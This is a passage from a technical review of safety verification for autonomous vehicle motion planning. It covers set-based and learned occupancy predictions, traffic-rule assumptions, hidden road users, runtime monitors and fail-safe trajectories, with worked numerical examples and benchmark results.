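The time needed for a check also varies with the traffic. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff note that a vehicle at a busy urban intersection can have from a few to more than 100 road users around it. A planner that predicts traffic by simulating sample futures can save time by simulating fewer or by ignoring some road users, but then it may miss a collision. With set-based prediction, a cruder calculation gives a larger region, which may make the vehicle more cautious but not less safe. Gruber and Althoff used this property to build an anytime algorithm, which the vehicle can interrupt after a short start-up phase and still get a valid result. More time improves the result.

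The algorithm divides the planning horizon into intervals of 0.1 seconds and treats each road user separately. It uses three models of how a road user might move. The simplest lets the road user change velocity instantly and move at any speed up to a maximum, like the obstacle in the passive safety proof. The second limits acceleration, and the third assumes that the road user follows the lanes. Each model gives a region of positions the road user might reach. If the assumptions of all three models hold, each region contains every position the road user could reach, and so does the overlap of the three regions.

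In each cycle, the algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It reuses the regions from the previous cycle for all intervals except the last. These remain valid because new measurements can only narrow down where the road user will be.
2. For the last interval, it computes a region with the simplest model and compares it with the ego vehicle's planned position. If the two overlap, it adds the next model, keeps only the positions that both models allow, and compares again. It does the same for earlier intervals if the ego vehicle's plan has changed and now touches an old region.
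3. If time remains, it refines the regions with the models it has not yet used, so that the next cycle starts with smaller ones.

If the algorithm cannot verify the plan in time, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it verified earlier.

Gruber and Althoff tested the method on two benchmark scenes with a horizon of 1.7 seconds. For a left turn at an intersection with three other vehicles, verification took 12 milliseconds, 7.9 times faster than computing every model for every interval. For a lane change on a three-lane highway with two other vehicles, it took 3 milliseconds and was 47.4 times faster. The full computation would have taken about 95 milliseconds at the intersection and 142 milliseconds on the highway, and the highway time exceeds a decision period of 0.1 seconds. The speedup was smaller at the intersection mainly because one vehicle there required all three models.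 Both measurements exclude the refinement in step 3 because Gruber and Althoff stopped the algorithm as soon as it had verified the plan.

The advantage shrinks when another driver breaks an assumption. If a vehicle exceeds the assumed speed limit or leaves its lane, the algorithm relaxes or drops that assumption. The old regions may then be too small, so the algorithm has to compute new ones for every interval. An unexpected lane change therefore slows verification when the ego vehicle most needs a new plan.

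### Plans that keep switching

With a decision period of 0.1 seconds, a five-second lane change spans 50 decisions. If changing lanes and staying behind the lead vehicle look almost equally good, small differences in the sensor data can switch the choice back and forth, and the vehicle may end up straddling two lanes. To guard against this in their simulations, Lin and colleagues included the last five actions and an instruction not to change lanes too often in the prompt for GPT-4o.

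*Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, describes a related failure in Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. In a qualifying task with left turns into traffic, Alice got stuck in the middle of an intersection, repeatedly stopping and starting, and almost collided.

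Alice had a relatively slow path planner and a fast obstacle-avoidance system, which braked if the vehicle came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. Another controller restricted steering at low speeds to protect the steering mechanism. When the planned path had a sharp left turn, Alice could not turn tightly enough from low speed and left the path. The obstacle-avoidance system then braked, which kept the speed low, and the cycle repeated. The fault appeared only when all three components interacted in this way, and the team had not found it in thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test drives. Adding a faster layer to a slow planner can therefore create new problems, even if the fast layer works as intended.

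Wongpiromsarn and colleagues then proved that Alice would stay within a fixed distance of its path under certain conditions. Each new path must start at the vehicle's current position and roughly match its heading. Sharper turns must come after longer segments, because the vehicle needs distance to settle onto its path before turning again. The brakes must not come on at very low speeds or stay on too long. Every segment must be longer than twice the distance the vehicle covers in one control period, plus a fixed allowance for how far it may already be from the path. A shorter control period therefore allows shorter segments, but the planner still cannot change the path arbitrarily.

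Frequent replanning does not guarantee progress either. Mitsch and colleagues point out that an unrestricted obstacle could block the robot's path, then move to block the new path the robot chooses. To prove that a robot can get across an intersection, they had to assume that the crossing obstacle never drops below a minimum speed.

### Short horizons and short-lived predictions

A planner that decides often must still look far enough ahead to complete a manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues compared planning horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps of 0.04 seconds (0.4, 1 and 2 seconds in total) on 800 recorded urban scenarios. The share of scenarios in which they found a safe action did not fall with longer horizons, even though the ego vehicle had to avoid collisions for longer. They explain that short horizons often left too little time to finish a lane change. Their model limits sideways acceleration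 to 4 m/s², so moving 3.5 metres to the side and ending with no sideways speed takes at least 1.9 seconds.

Longer horizons cause a different problem for set-based prediction because the predicted regions keep growing. A car that can move at up to 20 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 34 metres of its starting point after 1.7 seconds, and within 100 metres after 5 seconds. In their driving simulations, Lin and colleagues used a horizon of 3 seconds with most-likely predictions but only 1.6 seconds with set-based ones. Gruber and Althoff avoid this problem by planning a long manoeuvre, such as overtaking, with most-likely predictions and verifying only its next part, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. As the vehicle proceeds, new measurements reduce the uncertainty, and later parts of the plan may then pass verification. A short decision period is useful here because the vehicle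 commits to only a small part of the plan at a time.

How fast a prediction loses its value depends on what the other driver does. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that predicts the regions a vehicle could occupy from its recent behaviour instead of from everything it could physically do. A filter estimates how strongly the vehicle is accelerating and turning from noisy measurements of its position and speed. The method encloses the last five estimates in a zonotope, a symmetric convex shape stored as a centre and a short list of directions. It then adds a small margin, assumes that the vehicle's acceleration and turning will stay within this range, and computes where the vehicle could be at each of the next ten 0.2-second steps.

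In a 30-second simulation of one vehicle, the method made 150 predictions for each step. The predicted region contained the vehicle's position in 100 percent of cases one and two steps ahead, 90.67 percent five steps ahead and 76.67 percent ten steps (two seconds) ahead. Most errors came when the vehicle changed its manoeuvre, for example from driving straight to turning, because the recent measurements still reflected the old behaviour. After a change, the regions grew to cover both the old and the new behaviour, then shrank once the new one had continued for a while.

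The regions were much smaller than those from a fixed set that covered all the vehicle's behaviour during the simulation, which Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues considered too large for motion planning. They argue that errors in predictions further ahead are not critical because the method updates the predictions before those times arrive. This works if the ego vehicle can still change its plan after the update, but braking from 20 m/s to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds, and the predictions were fully reliable only for the first 0.4 seconds. If the ego vehicle has entered a gap based on a two-second prediction, a better prediction 0.2 seconds later may come too late for it to stop.

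The perfect score for the first two steps is also weaker evidence than it appears. With no errors in 150 independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 2 percent, or one error every ten seconds at five predictions per second. The uncertainty is greater here because successive predictions for one vehicle are not independent. The score also depends on an adjustable safety margin around the regions. A larger margin keeps the regions reliable for more steps but uses up some of the space the method was meant to save.

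## Can a plan be checked against every move other vehicles might make?

A region based on a vehicle's recent behaviour is least reliable when the driver starts a new manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Most set-based predictions therefore start from everything the vehicle could physically do, then remove whatever the road layout and traffic rules exclude. The guarantee covers only the moves that remain, so its value depends on which moves the designer removed.

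### From a measured car to a region

Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, worked out the method for roads with forks and several lanes. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extended it to hidden road users and to more of the traffic rules. In each planning cycle, the software goes through these steps:

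1. It encloses each road user's position, heading, speed and size in ranges wide enough to cover the measurement error.
2. It sets limits on how the road user can move. By default, Koschi and Althoff let motor vehicles accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s² and exceed the speed limit by 20 percent.
3. For each short time interval up to the planning horizon, it computes a region that contains every position the road user could reach.
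4. It removes the parts of the region that lie off the road or that the road user could reach only by breaking a rule.
5. It compares the rest with the space that the ego vehicle would occupy in the same interval. If the two never overlap, the plan passes.

The software checks whole time intervals because checks at separate instants could miss a collision between them. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10 metres in half a second. Long intervals can cause false alarms, since two vehicles may pass through the same place at different times within one interval. Althoff and Magdici suggest starting with half-second intervals and halving any in which an overlap appears. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, also enlarge the ego vehicle's space to cover deviations that sensor noise and an imperfect controller could cause.

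The basic region is a circle. If a vehicle can accelerate at up to a in any direction, then after t seconds its centre lies within

½at²

of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The software then adds the size of the vehicle's body.

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car in the next lane both travel at 20 m/s. Each car is 1.8 metres wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, the measurements are exact, and a is 8 m/s². The other car's side is 0.85 metres from the lane marking and 1.7 metres from the strip of road that the ego vehicle will use. If the other car's body stays parallel to the lane, its region crosses the marking after 0.46 seconds, reaches the ego vehicle's strip after 0.65 seconds and covers the full width of the ego lane after 1.04 seconds. No driver completes a lane change that fast, and a car that swerved this hard would still be moving sideways at 8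 m/s after one second. The region includes these positions because the car could reach them.

The danger to the ego vehicle also depends on its position along the road. Suppose the other car's rear bumper is 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the region the other car could occupy reaches it after 1.6 seconds, because the other driver could brake hard while drifting across. If it holds its speed for only 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², the region never reaches it, because even under the hardest possible braking the other car would stop 6 metres beyond where the ego vehicle stops. A verified plan therefore ends in a fail-safe trajectory.

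Braking does not help if the other car is directly alongside, because in 0.65 seconds the ego vehicle can fall back by only 1.7 metres, less than half a car's length. Unless the ego vehicle has room to steer away, it will be within the region the other car could reach. If physical limits were the only constraint on other cars' predicted moves, the ego vehicle could hardly verify any plan on a road where cars drive beside it.

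### Legal safety

A plan can be checked against every move that the traffic rules allow, on the assumption that other drivers obey the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines legal safety to mean that autonomous vehicles never cause accidents, although other road users may do anything that the rules allow. Unlike a passively safe vehicle, a legally safe one may be moving when a collision occurs, provided that someone else broke a rule. Koschi and Althoff give the example of a driver who hits the ego vehicle from behind, which no plan can rule out.

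They expect the objection that nobody can restrict what other people do. They answer that a guarantee that assumes others obey traffic law is better than no guarantee, which is what they think most probabilistic methods offer. This is reasonable as long as users know the guarantee depends on that assumption. Lin and colleagues' system has the same condition, since it rules out collisions only for behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and models.

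Koschi and Althoff take their rules mainly from the Vienna Convention. They treat lane changes as follows:

- A change into a neighbouring lane with the same direction of travel stays in the prediction. The user can choose to exclude such changes, but the default settings do not.
- A change into a lane for oncoming traffic drops out. The convention permits overtaking there only if it does not endanger or hinder oncoming traffic, so Koschi and Althoff treat it as forbidden near the ego vehicle.
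- A move into the ego lane drops out if it would leave less than the safe distance in front of the ego vehicle.
- A move across a merge, fork or junction drops out if someone else has priority, provided that the map or the traffic lights tell the software who has it.

The safe-distance rule makes it possible to drive beside other cars. It uses the formula for following a lead vehicle, with a one-second reaction delay for the ego vehicle. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and have equal brakes, the required distance is 20 metres, ignoring a small allowance for the ego vehicle's own acceleration. Under the rule, the car 10 metres ahead in the next lane can enter the ego lane only after it has pulled further ahead. If it then brakes as hard as it can, the ego vehicle still has room to stop. A car directly alongside cannot enter until it has passed. Where the other car's speed is uncertain, the software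 uses the highest possible value, which shortens the required distance, so the rule removes less from the prediction.

However, a prediction that uses the safe-distance rule leaves out some cut-ins that drivers actually make, such as the one in the earlier example, where a car cut in 20 metres ahead of an ego vehicle that needed 37.5 metres. The ego vehicle could therefore follow a legally safe plan and still hit the other car if that car braked straight after cutting in. Legal safety treats this collision as the other driver's fault, but that does not make it less likely.

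### When a driver breaks a rule

In every planning cycle, the software compares what each road user is doing with the limits it has assumed. If a car brakes at 9 m/s², the software raises that car's limit to 9.5 m/s², the measured value plus a threshold. If a car enters a lane for oncoming traffic, the software allows that car to use all lanes from then on. If a car leaves the mapped lanes, the software uses only the acceleration circle, because the other calculations require a road. These changes apply only to the road user that broke the rule. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the same research group, also works this way.

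No such correction is needed when a driver cuts in too closely. The safe-distance rule applies only to vehicles beside or behind the ego vehicle, so once the car is ahead in the ego lane, the software predicts its motion as it would for any other lead vehicle, including the possibility of full braking.

Dropping a rule that limits how other vehicles move can only enlarge the region the prediction says they might occupy. Althoff and Magdici point out that if a designer forgets a rule, the ego vehicle therefore becomes more cautious, not less safe.

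But the software can drop a rule only after it detects a violation. The plan the ego vehicle is carrying out at that point, including the fallback at its end, was safe on the assumption that the other driver would obey the rule. For such cases, Koschi and Althoff refer to fail-safe trajectories and to a mode that reduces the severity of an unavoidable collision, but these do not guarantee that the ego vehicle will stay safe after a prohibited lane change.

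Koschi and Althoff also recorded how often road users broke their assumptions. In March 2019 they ran their prediction software in a BMW on four drives along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. They counted 90,779 motor vehicles, though the totals appear to count each road user once per planning cycle. The software raised the acceleration limit for 0.03 percent of these vehicles and the speed limit for 0.21 percent, and it dropped a lane or road rule for 2.27 percent. It dropped the road rule for 31 percent of the cyclists counted.

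Most of these violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, such as a missing cycle lane, so the counts overstate how often people misbehaved. They still matter for the guarantee because the prediction is wrong whether the driver left the lane or the map shows the lane in the wrong place. The published counts do not include drivers who merged too closely in front of the ego vehicle, the violation that matters most for cut-ins.

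### Hidden vehicles

A region for every detected vehicle does not account for one the sensors have missed, such as a stopped car hidden until the lead vehicle changes lanes. Koschi and Althoff therefore add "phantom" road users wherever a lane crosses the edge of the field of view, which they define as the area where the sensors are certain to detect every road user. A phantom on a crossing road may have any permitted speed, while one further along the ego vehicle's own lane is a stationary vehicle. In a simulated city intersection where other traffic blocked part of the view, the software added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

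With phantoms, the proof can cover a cut-out, but the ego vehicle has to keep much further back. In the earlier example, it travelled at 25 m/s with a safe distance of 37.5 metres and needed 89.6 metres to stop. If the lead vehicle completely hides the road beyond it, a phantom could be standing just past the visible stretch, so the ego vehicle would need about 90 metres of clear road. A sensor that can detect objects beyond the lead vehicle would allow a shorter gap. The drives near Munich did not test this, because the software assumed a rectangular field of view, 100 metres by 60, with nothing hidden inside it.

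### Regions that fill the road

The radius ½at² grows with the square of time. At 8 m/s² it is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. The edge of the road stops the sideways growth, and engine power and the speed limit slow the forward growth. Still, after three seconds, a car that started at 20 m/s could be anywhere from 25 metres ahead, if it braked to a stop, to 71 metres ahead, if it accelerated up to the engine limit that Koschi and Althoff use. Its region is a stretch of road about 46 metres long, plus the length of the car, and extends into neighbouring lanes wherever the rules permit. In dense traffic, several such regions can join up. Pek, Koschi and Althoff warn that they may eventually block the whole drivable area, so that no plan passes the check even though a human driver would see plenty of room.

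A more precise calculation would not shrink the predicted regions much. Althoff and Magdici compared their regions with a detailed model of a BMW 320i that included suspension and tyres. A search program steered the model in many ways and recorded where it went. The search took around ten hours, whereas the prediction took a fraction of a second. In every time interval, the model got close to the edge of the predicted region, so a real car could reach most of that region. The regions are large mainly because they include extreme manoeuvres that drivers rarely attempt.

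One way to shrink the predicted occupancies is to account for how vehicles affect one another. Koschi and Althoff do this in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, for instance by using the fact that a car cannot drive through a stationary one. They left this optional step out of the 2020 experiments.

Another way is to verify only the first part of a plan together with a fail-safe trajectory, as Pek, Koschi and Althoff do. The two together must last long enough for the ego vehicle to reach a safe state. Braking from 20 m/s to a stop at 8 m/s², for example, takes 2.5 seconds. On the drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff used a horizon of three seconds. When the ego vehicle was going too fast to stop within that time, they required the plan to end at a safe distance from other traffic instead.

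Missing information can also prevent the software from finding a safe trajectory, as happened in one recorded scene. The map did not show that the ego vehicle had priority over an oncoming car, so the car's region extended across the ego lane. The map also had no lane for a nearby cyclist, so the software had only the acceleration circle for that cyclist.

### Accepting a small risk

A planner can choose from more trajectories if it may ignore very unlikely moves. Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, argue that methods with absolute guarantees are often too cautious because they must account for extremely unlikely events. Their planner takes a probability distribution for each obstacle's position and a risk limit set by the user, such as one percent. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision and accepts only trajectories whose bound is within the limit. The calculation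 works for many kinds of distribution, but the bound may be wrong if the distribution is inaccurate.

That distribution can be wrong in either direction. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*, tested regions made from normal distributions. They drew an ellipse at two standard deviations around each predicted position, which should contain the true position in about 86 percent of cases. On one set of traffic scenarios, the ellipses contained it in 95.1 percent of cases one second ahead and 91.9 percent four seconds ahead. On recordings from an intersection in Tianjin, the figures were 63.8 and 45.6 percent. A planner that relied on the stated probabilities would have been more cautious than necessary in the first set of scenarios and not cautious enough at the intersection.

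Conformal prediction does not require a correct distribution because it relies on measured prediction errors. Suppose an engineer has a model that predicts other vehicles' trajectories and 999 recorded cases that the model has not seen. For each case, the engineer finds the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over two seconds, then takes the 950th smallest of these distances as a radius. If the next case comes from the same population as the recorded ones, the vehicle will stay within this radius of its predicted position throughout the two seconds with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives a large radius.

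The guarantee is an average over all cases. If drivers change lanes in five percent of them, the regions could miss every lane change and still reach 95 percent coverage. An engineer who cares about cut-ins would have to calibrate on them separately, which takes many more recordings.

The guarantee also depends on the next case resembling the recorded ones. Regions calibrated on a motorway at rush hour carry no guarantee in a city at night. Other drivers may also react to the ego vehicle, for example by speeding up to close a gap it is heading for, whereas the recordings show how people responded to someone else's driving. The planner also looks for situations in which the predicted regions leave it room, and the regions may be too small more often in these situations than in general. In all these cases the true coverage could fall below 95 percent, and the theorem does not limit how far.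 *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) refers to versions of conformal prediction that allow for a mismatch between the calibration data and later use. To apply one, the engineer needs a bound on the size of the mismatch.

### Tests against recorded traffic

Recordings of traffic can be used to check whether the predicted regions contain what drivers did. Althoff and Magdici used 45 minutes of morning traffic on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, filmed in June 2005. Throughout the recording, they repeatedly predicted each car's region two seconds ahead, allowing lane changes and limiting acceleration to 10 m/s². None of the 1,074 vehicles left its region. This supports the physical limits, but a single stretch of motorway has no junctions or oncoming traffic and few places where a map could be wrong.

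In 2024, Shao and colleagues took a different approach, which they called dynamic occupancy sets. They trained a neural network to draw an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position, penalizing it for missing the true position and for the ellipse's area. On the CommonRoad collection of traffic scenarios, the ellipses contained the true position in 96.9 percent of cases one second ahead, 91.2 percent at two seconds and 81.1 percent at four. At the Tianjin intersection, the figures were 95.6 percent at one second and 78.6 percent at four.

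With different settings, coverage at four seconds rose from 81.1 to 96.2 percent, but the ellipses became about seven times larger. Shao and colleagues concluded that complete coverage might require too much space for long predictions, and they preferred smaller regions with adequate coverage. They also counted a prediction as correct if the ellipse contained a single point, the vehicle's position, so a car's front corner could have been well outside it.

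In November 2026, Dong, Zhan and colleagues (2026) reported a stricter test in *FloCOS*, comparing several methods on 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic. They predicted the region one vehicle would occupy in each scenario and counted a success only if that region contained the whole vehicle at every 0.1-second step. Their own method trains a neural network to produce eight polygons for each vehicle. The polygons need not touch, so if a car might either turn or go straight, the space between the two paths can stay free. They also placed a simulated ego vehicle in each scenario and recorded how often it got through without colliding, leaving the road or failing to find a plan.

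| Type of region | Whole vehicle inside for 1 s | Whole vehicle inside for 2 s | Average area over 2 s (vehicle = 1) | Ego vehicle got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-rule regions, adapted from Koschi and Althoff | 86.4% | 83.3% | 8.59 | 3.1% |
| Conformal regions | 82.5% | 81.5% | 4.72 | 10.7% |
| Regions from a model's probability distribution | 72.8% | 69.7% | 2.18 | 85.2% |
| Learned ellipses, adapted from Shao and colleagues | 99.6% | 98.8% | 3.98 | 59.1% |
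| FloCOS polygons | 99.7% | 99.3% | 3.10 | 85.6% |

The traffic-rule regions were the largest, yet they surprisingly missed one vehicle in six. By construction, such a region can miss a vehicle only if an assumption, a measurement or the map is wrong, or if the software has a fault. Dong and colleagues adapted the method themselves and do not explain the misses, so the original might have performed differently. Still, the misses show that a proof of containment is of little use without reliable inputs. The ego vehicle got through in only 3.1 percent of scenarios, whereas *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that verified planning was not overly conservative in tests with recorded traffic.

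The conformal regions contained the vehicle in 81.5 percent of cases over two seconds. Dong and colleagues do not state their target level, so the regions may have fallen short of it, or the target may have been low.

The learned polygons had the best coverage and left the ego vehicle enough room, but they come with no proof. They missed seven vehicles in 1,000. In similar traffic, an ego vehicle that made new two-second predictions for three surrounding vehicles every two seconds would have a miss about every 95 seconds. Few of these misses would lead to a collision, because the ego vehicle would also have to be in the part of the road that the region left out. The regions from a probability distribution missed three vehicles in ten, yet the ego vehicle still got through almost as often as with the polygons.

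The other vehicles in these simulations repeated their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did. The 99.3 percent coverage therefore applies to drivers who do not react to the ego vehicle, and it could be lower for drivers who do.

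## How can the vehicle change its behaviour when traffic departs from the plan?

Neither learned regions nor those based on traffic rules contain every move that drivers make. The ego vehicle therefore has to detect moves by other vehicles that its plan did not allow for and respond to them safely.

### Noticing the departure

A runtime monitor can check whether events on the road match the model used in a proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from a proved model. A theorem prover does the slow work before the drive, turning the model α into a formula that contains only arithmetic on values measured before and after a time step. On the road, software inserts the latest measurements into the formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that if the formula holds, α could have produced the change, and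 the safety proof also covers the new state.

Suppose that in the model α, the lead vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s² and stays in its lane, and at most 0.1 seconds pass between decisions. The formula then requires that after 0.1 seconds the lead vehicle has slowed by no more than 0.8 m/s and is still between its lane markings. If it has crossed a marking, the formula is false and the monitor raises an alarm.

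A monitor can also sit between the controller and the actuators, block any command that the model does not permit, and substitute a safe one. It needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) could apply the method to a neural network that drives on a highway. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a fallback controller can recover from a violation that has had no permanent physical effect, such as a bad command that has not yet reached the actuators. A fallback controller cannot undo another driver's lane change. In that case the monitor's alarm means only that the proof no longer applies, and recovery depends on how much room the vehicle has left.

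Measurement errors make monitoring harder. If each measured speed can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, two measurements 0.1 seconds apart can misstate a car's deceleration by 2 m/s². Depending on its threshold, a monitor would then raise false alarms or miss some violations. Lane changes are also hard to detect early because they start slowly. In a smooth five-second change across 3.5 metres, a car takes about 1.3 seconds to move 0.375 metres sideways, when Regulation No. 157 treats the change as perceptible. A car 1.8 metres wide starts to cross the lane marking half a second later.

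### What each response needs

After a cut-in, the simplest response is to follow the new lead vehicle. In the earlier example, a car cut in 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s, where the safe distance was 37.5 metres. The ego vehicle needs less distance at a lower speed, so it does not have to drop back the full 17.5 metres. If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes gently at 2 m/s², the gap is safe again after 1.4 seconds, at 22 metres. With full braking at 6 m/s², the gap is safe after half a second. Both times exclude the reaction delay of 1.5 seconds, and the new lead vehicle must not brake hard before the gap is safe.

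If braking cannot prevent a collision, swerving sometimes can. Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, calculate the time needed to move a distance y sideways with sideways acceleration a_y, after a steering delay δ:

t = √(2y/a_y) + δ

To steer around a vehicle ahead, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least v·t, minus the distance that the vehicle ahead covers in time t. Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and t is the time it takes to move over, including the delay before it starts. In the earlier cut-out, a stopped car appeared 75 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, which needed 89.6 metres to stop. With the same delay of 1.5 seconds and a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle would move over by 3.5 metres in 2.6 seconds, travel 64.5 metres in that time, and miss the stopped car. It would still be moving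 sideways at that point, and straightening out in the new lane would take another 0.45 seconds, but it would still get past.

The distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. Above about 13 m/s (47 km/h), the ego vehicle can wait longer to swerve than to brake and still avoid a stationary obstacle, assuming equal delays and 6 m/s² of available acceleration for either manoeuvre.

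A swerve also needs a free lane and enough grip. After a cut-out, the former lead vehicle may be in the lane the ego vehicle would swerve into, and another car may be coming up behind. Tyres share their grip between steering and braking. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total, a swerve at 2.4 m/s² leaves 7.6 m/s² for braking, but one at 7 m/s² leaves only 3.9 m/s².

The ego vehicle may be changing lanes itself when another driver interferes. Pek and colleagues require it to keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in every lane that its body touches. Their proof assumes that these vehicles stay in their lanes. They also give responses for cases in which other drivers break the assumptions:

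| What the other driver does | Response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lanes ahead of the ego vehicle, after the ego vehicle has started its own change | Brake to restore the safe distance within a set time | Steer back into the old lane while braking, if it is free; otherwise brake fully |
| Moves into the gap from a third lane | Brake, or accelerate past so that the other car merges behind | Cancel the lane change, or return to the old lane |
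| Accelerates from behind and closes the gap | Accelerate to restore the distance | Move to the lane that the other car is not in |

The overtaking example belongs in the first row. A slower car pulls out 8 metres ahead while the ego vehicle closes at 7 m/s. If the ego vehicle takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to one metre before it responds, and it can neither brake in time nor steer back. With the 0.3-second delay that Pek and colleagues assume for automated vehicles, it can brake in time, using 6.2 metres of the gap.

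Postponing an overtaking manoeuvre is easier than aborting it, because the ego vehicle still has a safe distance in its own lane. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) therefore uses separate conditions for starting and continuing a lane change. The ego vehicle may start only if the change is legal and the gap is sufficient, and may continue only while the target lane stays clear.

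Pek and colleagues tested their responses on 100 million randomly generated lane changes, of which their method classified about 60.2 million as safe. One other vehicle then misbehaved in each of these safe lane changes, which made about 20 million of them unsafe. Cars merging from a third lane caused 73.6 percent of the unsafe cases, cars accelerating from behind caused 24.6 percent, and lane changes by the vehicle ahead or behind caused 1.8 percent. The ego vehicle avoided a collision every time, and in 99.9 percent of cases it did so without emergency braking. However, no response can help if a car swerves into the ego vehicle's side, so the random cases probably included few or no such swerves.

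### A checked fallback at every step

The ego vehicle can look for a response after the other driver has moved, but it may not find one. Fail-safe planning makes sure that a response exists beforehand. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use the following cycle:

1. A planner proposes an intended trajectory, usually based on most-likely predictions.
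2. The verifier finds the last moment along this trajectory at which the ego vehicle could still avoid every permitted motion of the other road users.
3. From that moment, it computes a fail-safe trajectory.
4. If both parts pass the check, the ego vehicle adopts them. If not, it continues with the verified trajectory from the previous cycle, including the fallback at its end.

The proof that the ego vehicle always has a checked fallback is by induction over planning cycles. At the start, the vehicle is stationary, and its fallback is to stay there. If it has a checked fallback in one cycle, it also has one in the next, because either the new plan passes and comes with its own checked fallback, or the old fallback remains available. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same argument for planning around hidden road users and states two assumptions: the ego vehicle starts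 with a safe trajectory, and the predicted regions are either exact or too large.

The argument places no conditions on the intended trajectory. To demonstrate this, Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side. In a test, the planner accelerated a real car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. After seven seconds, the car switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the dummy.

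### Where a fallback may end

The check covers only a few seconds, so Pek and Althoff require the fallback to end in an invariably safe state, from which the ego vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely.

Computing all such states is too slow for a moving car, so the method uses two conditions, either of which is sufficient. The ego vehicle can keep the safe distance to the vehicle ahead, or enough distance to swerve into a free neighbouring lane.

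Stopping is not always enough, because a stationary vehicle can block another lane. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, accept a full stop as a safe state in urban areas unless the ego vehicle is merging into or crossing another lane. In that case, it needs a safe gap to enter.

A fallback that brakes gently is more comfortable but takes longer. From 9 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 2.25 seconds to stop at 4 m/s², the rate Orzechowski and colleagues chose, and half that time at 8 m/s². They assume other vehicles can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction, so the radius of the predicted region grows to 25 metres during the longer stop and 6 metres during the shorter one. With larger regions, fewer plans pass verification, and the ego vehicle has to use its fallback more often.

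### Computing the fallback

The planner must also find the fallback within a small part of the decision period. The general problem has many local optima that are far from the best solution, and a solver can get stuck at one of them. In a convex problem, any local optimum is the best solution overall. Pek and Althoff therefore approximate the task by two convex problems, one for motion along the road and one for sideways motion.

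The program first tests whether braking alone keeps the ego vehicle out of every predicted region. If not, it finds the time T until the ego vehicle would enter a region at constant speed. To move a distance d into the next lane within that time, starting with no sideways speed and with a steering delay δ, the ego vehicle needs a sideways acceleration of

a = 2d/(T − δ)²

For a 3.5-metre lane and a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is 2.4 m/s² if T is 2 seconds and 7 m/s² if T is 1.3 seconds. The program reserves that much grip for steering and plans the speed with the rest. It then plans the sideways motion, representing the car as three circles that must stay clear of the regions. If either planning problem has no solution, the ego vehicle keeps its previous fallback.

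In complicated scenes, separating the two motions can produce trajectories that a car cannot drive, so Pek and Althoff use only simple evasive manoeuvres. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three of their driving tests.

In one of these tests, the ego vehicle, a BMW 7-series, drove at 12.56 m/s. The software added a simulated car to its model of the surroundings, about 45 metres away in the left lane and travelling at 13.89 m/s. The simulated car cut into the ego lane and braked hard. After 3.25 seconds the ego vehicle began its fallback and swerved onto the shoulder, with a peak sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². It swerved because the method waits for the last safe moment, and swerving could start a quarter of a second later than braking. The safe distance under the test's braking limits was only about 4 metres, so the cut-in was permitted and the prediction already covered it.

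### Prohibited cut-ins and hidden objects

The induction fails after a prohibited cut-in because the software's prediction excludes this move. The stored fallback might be to brake behind the old lead vehicle. Braking is still sensible, but nobody has shown that it is enough. In the earlier example, it is not enough if the new lead vehicle immediately brakes as hard as it can.

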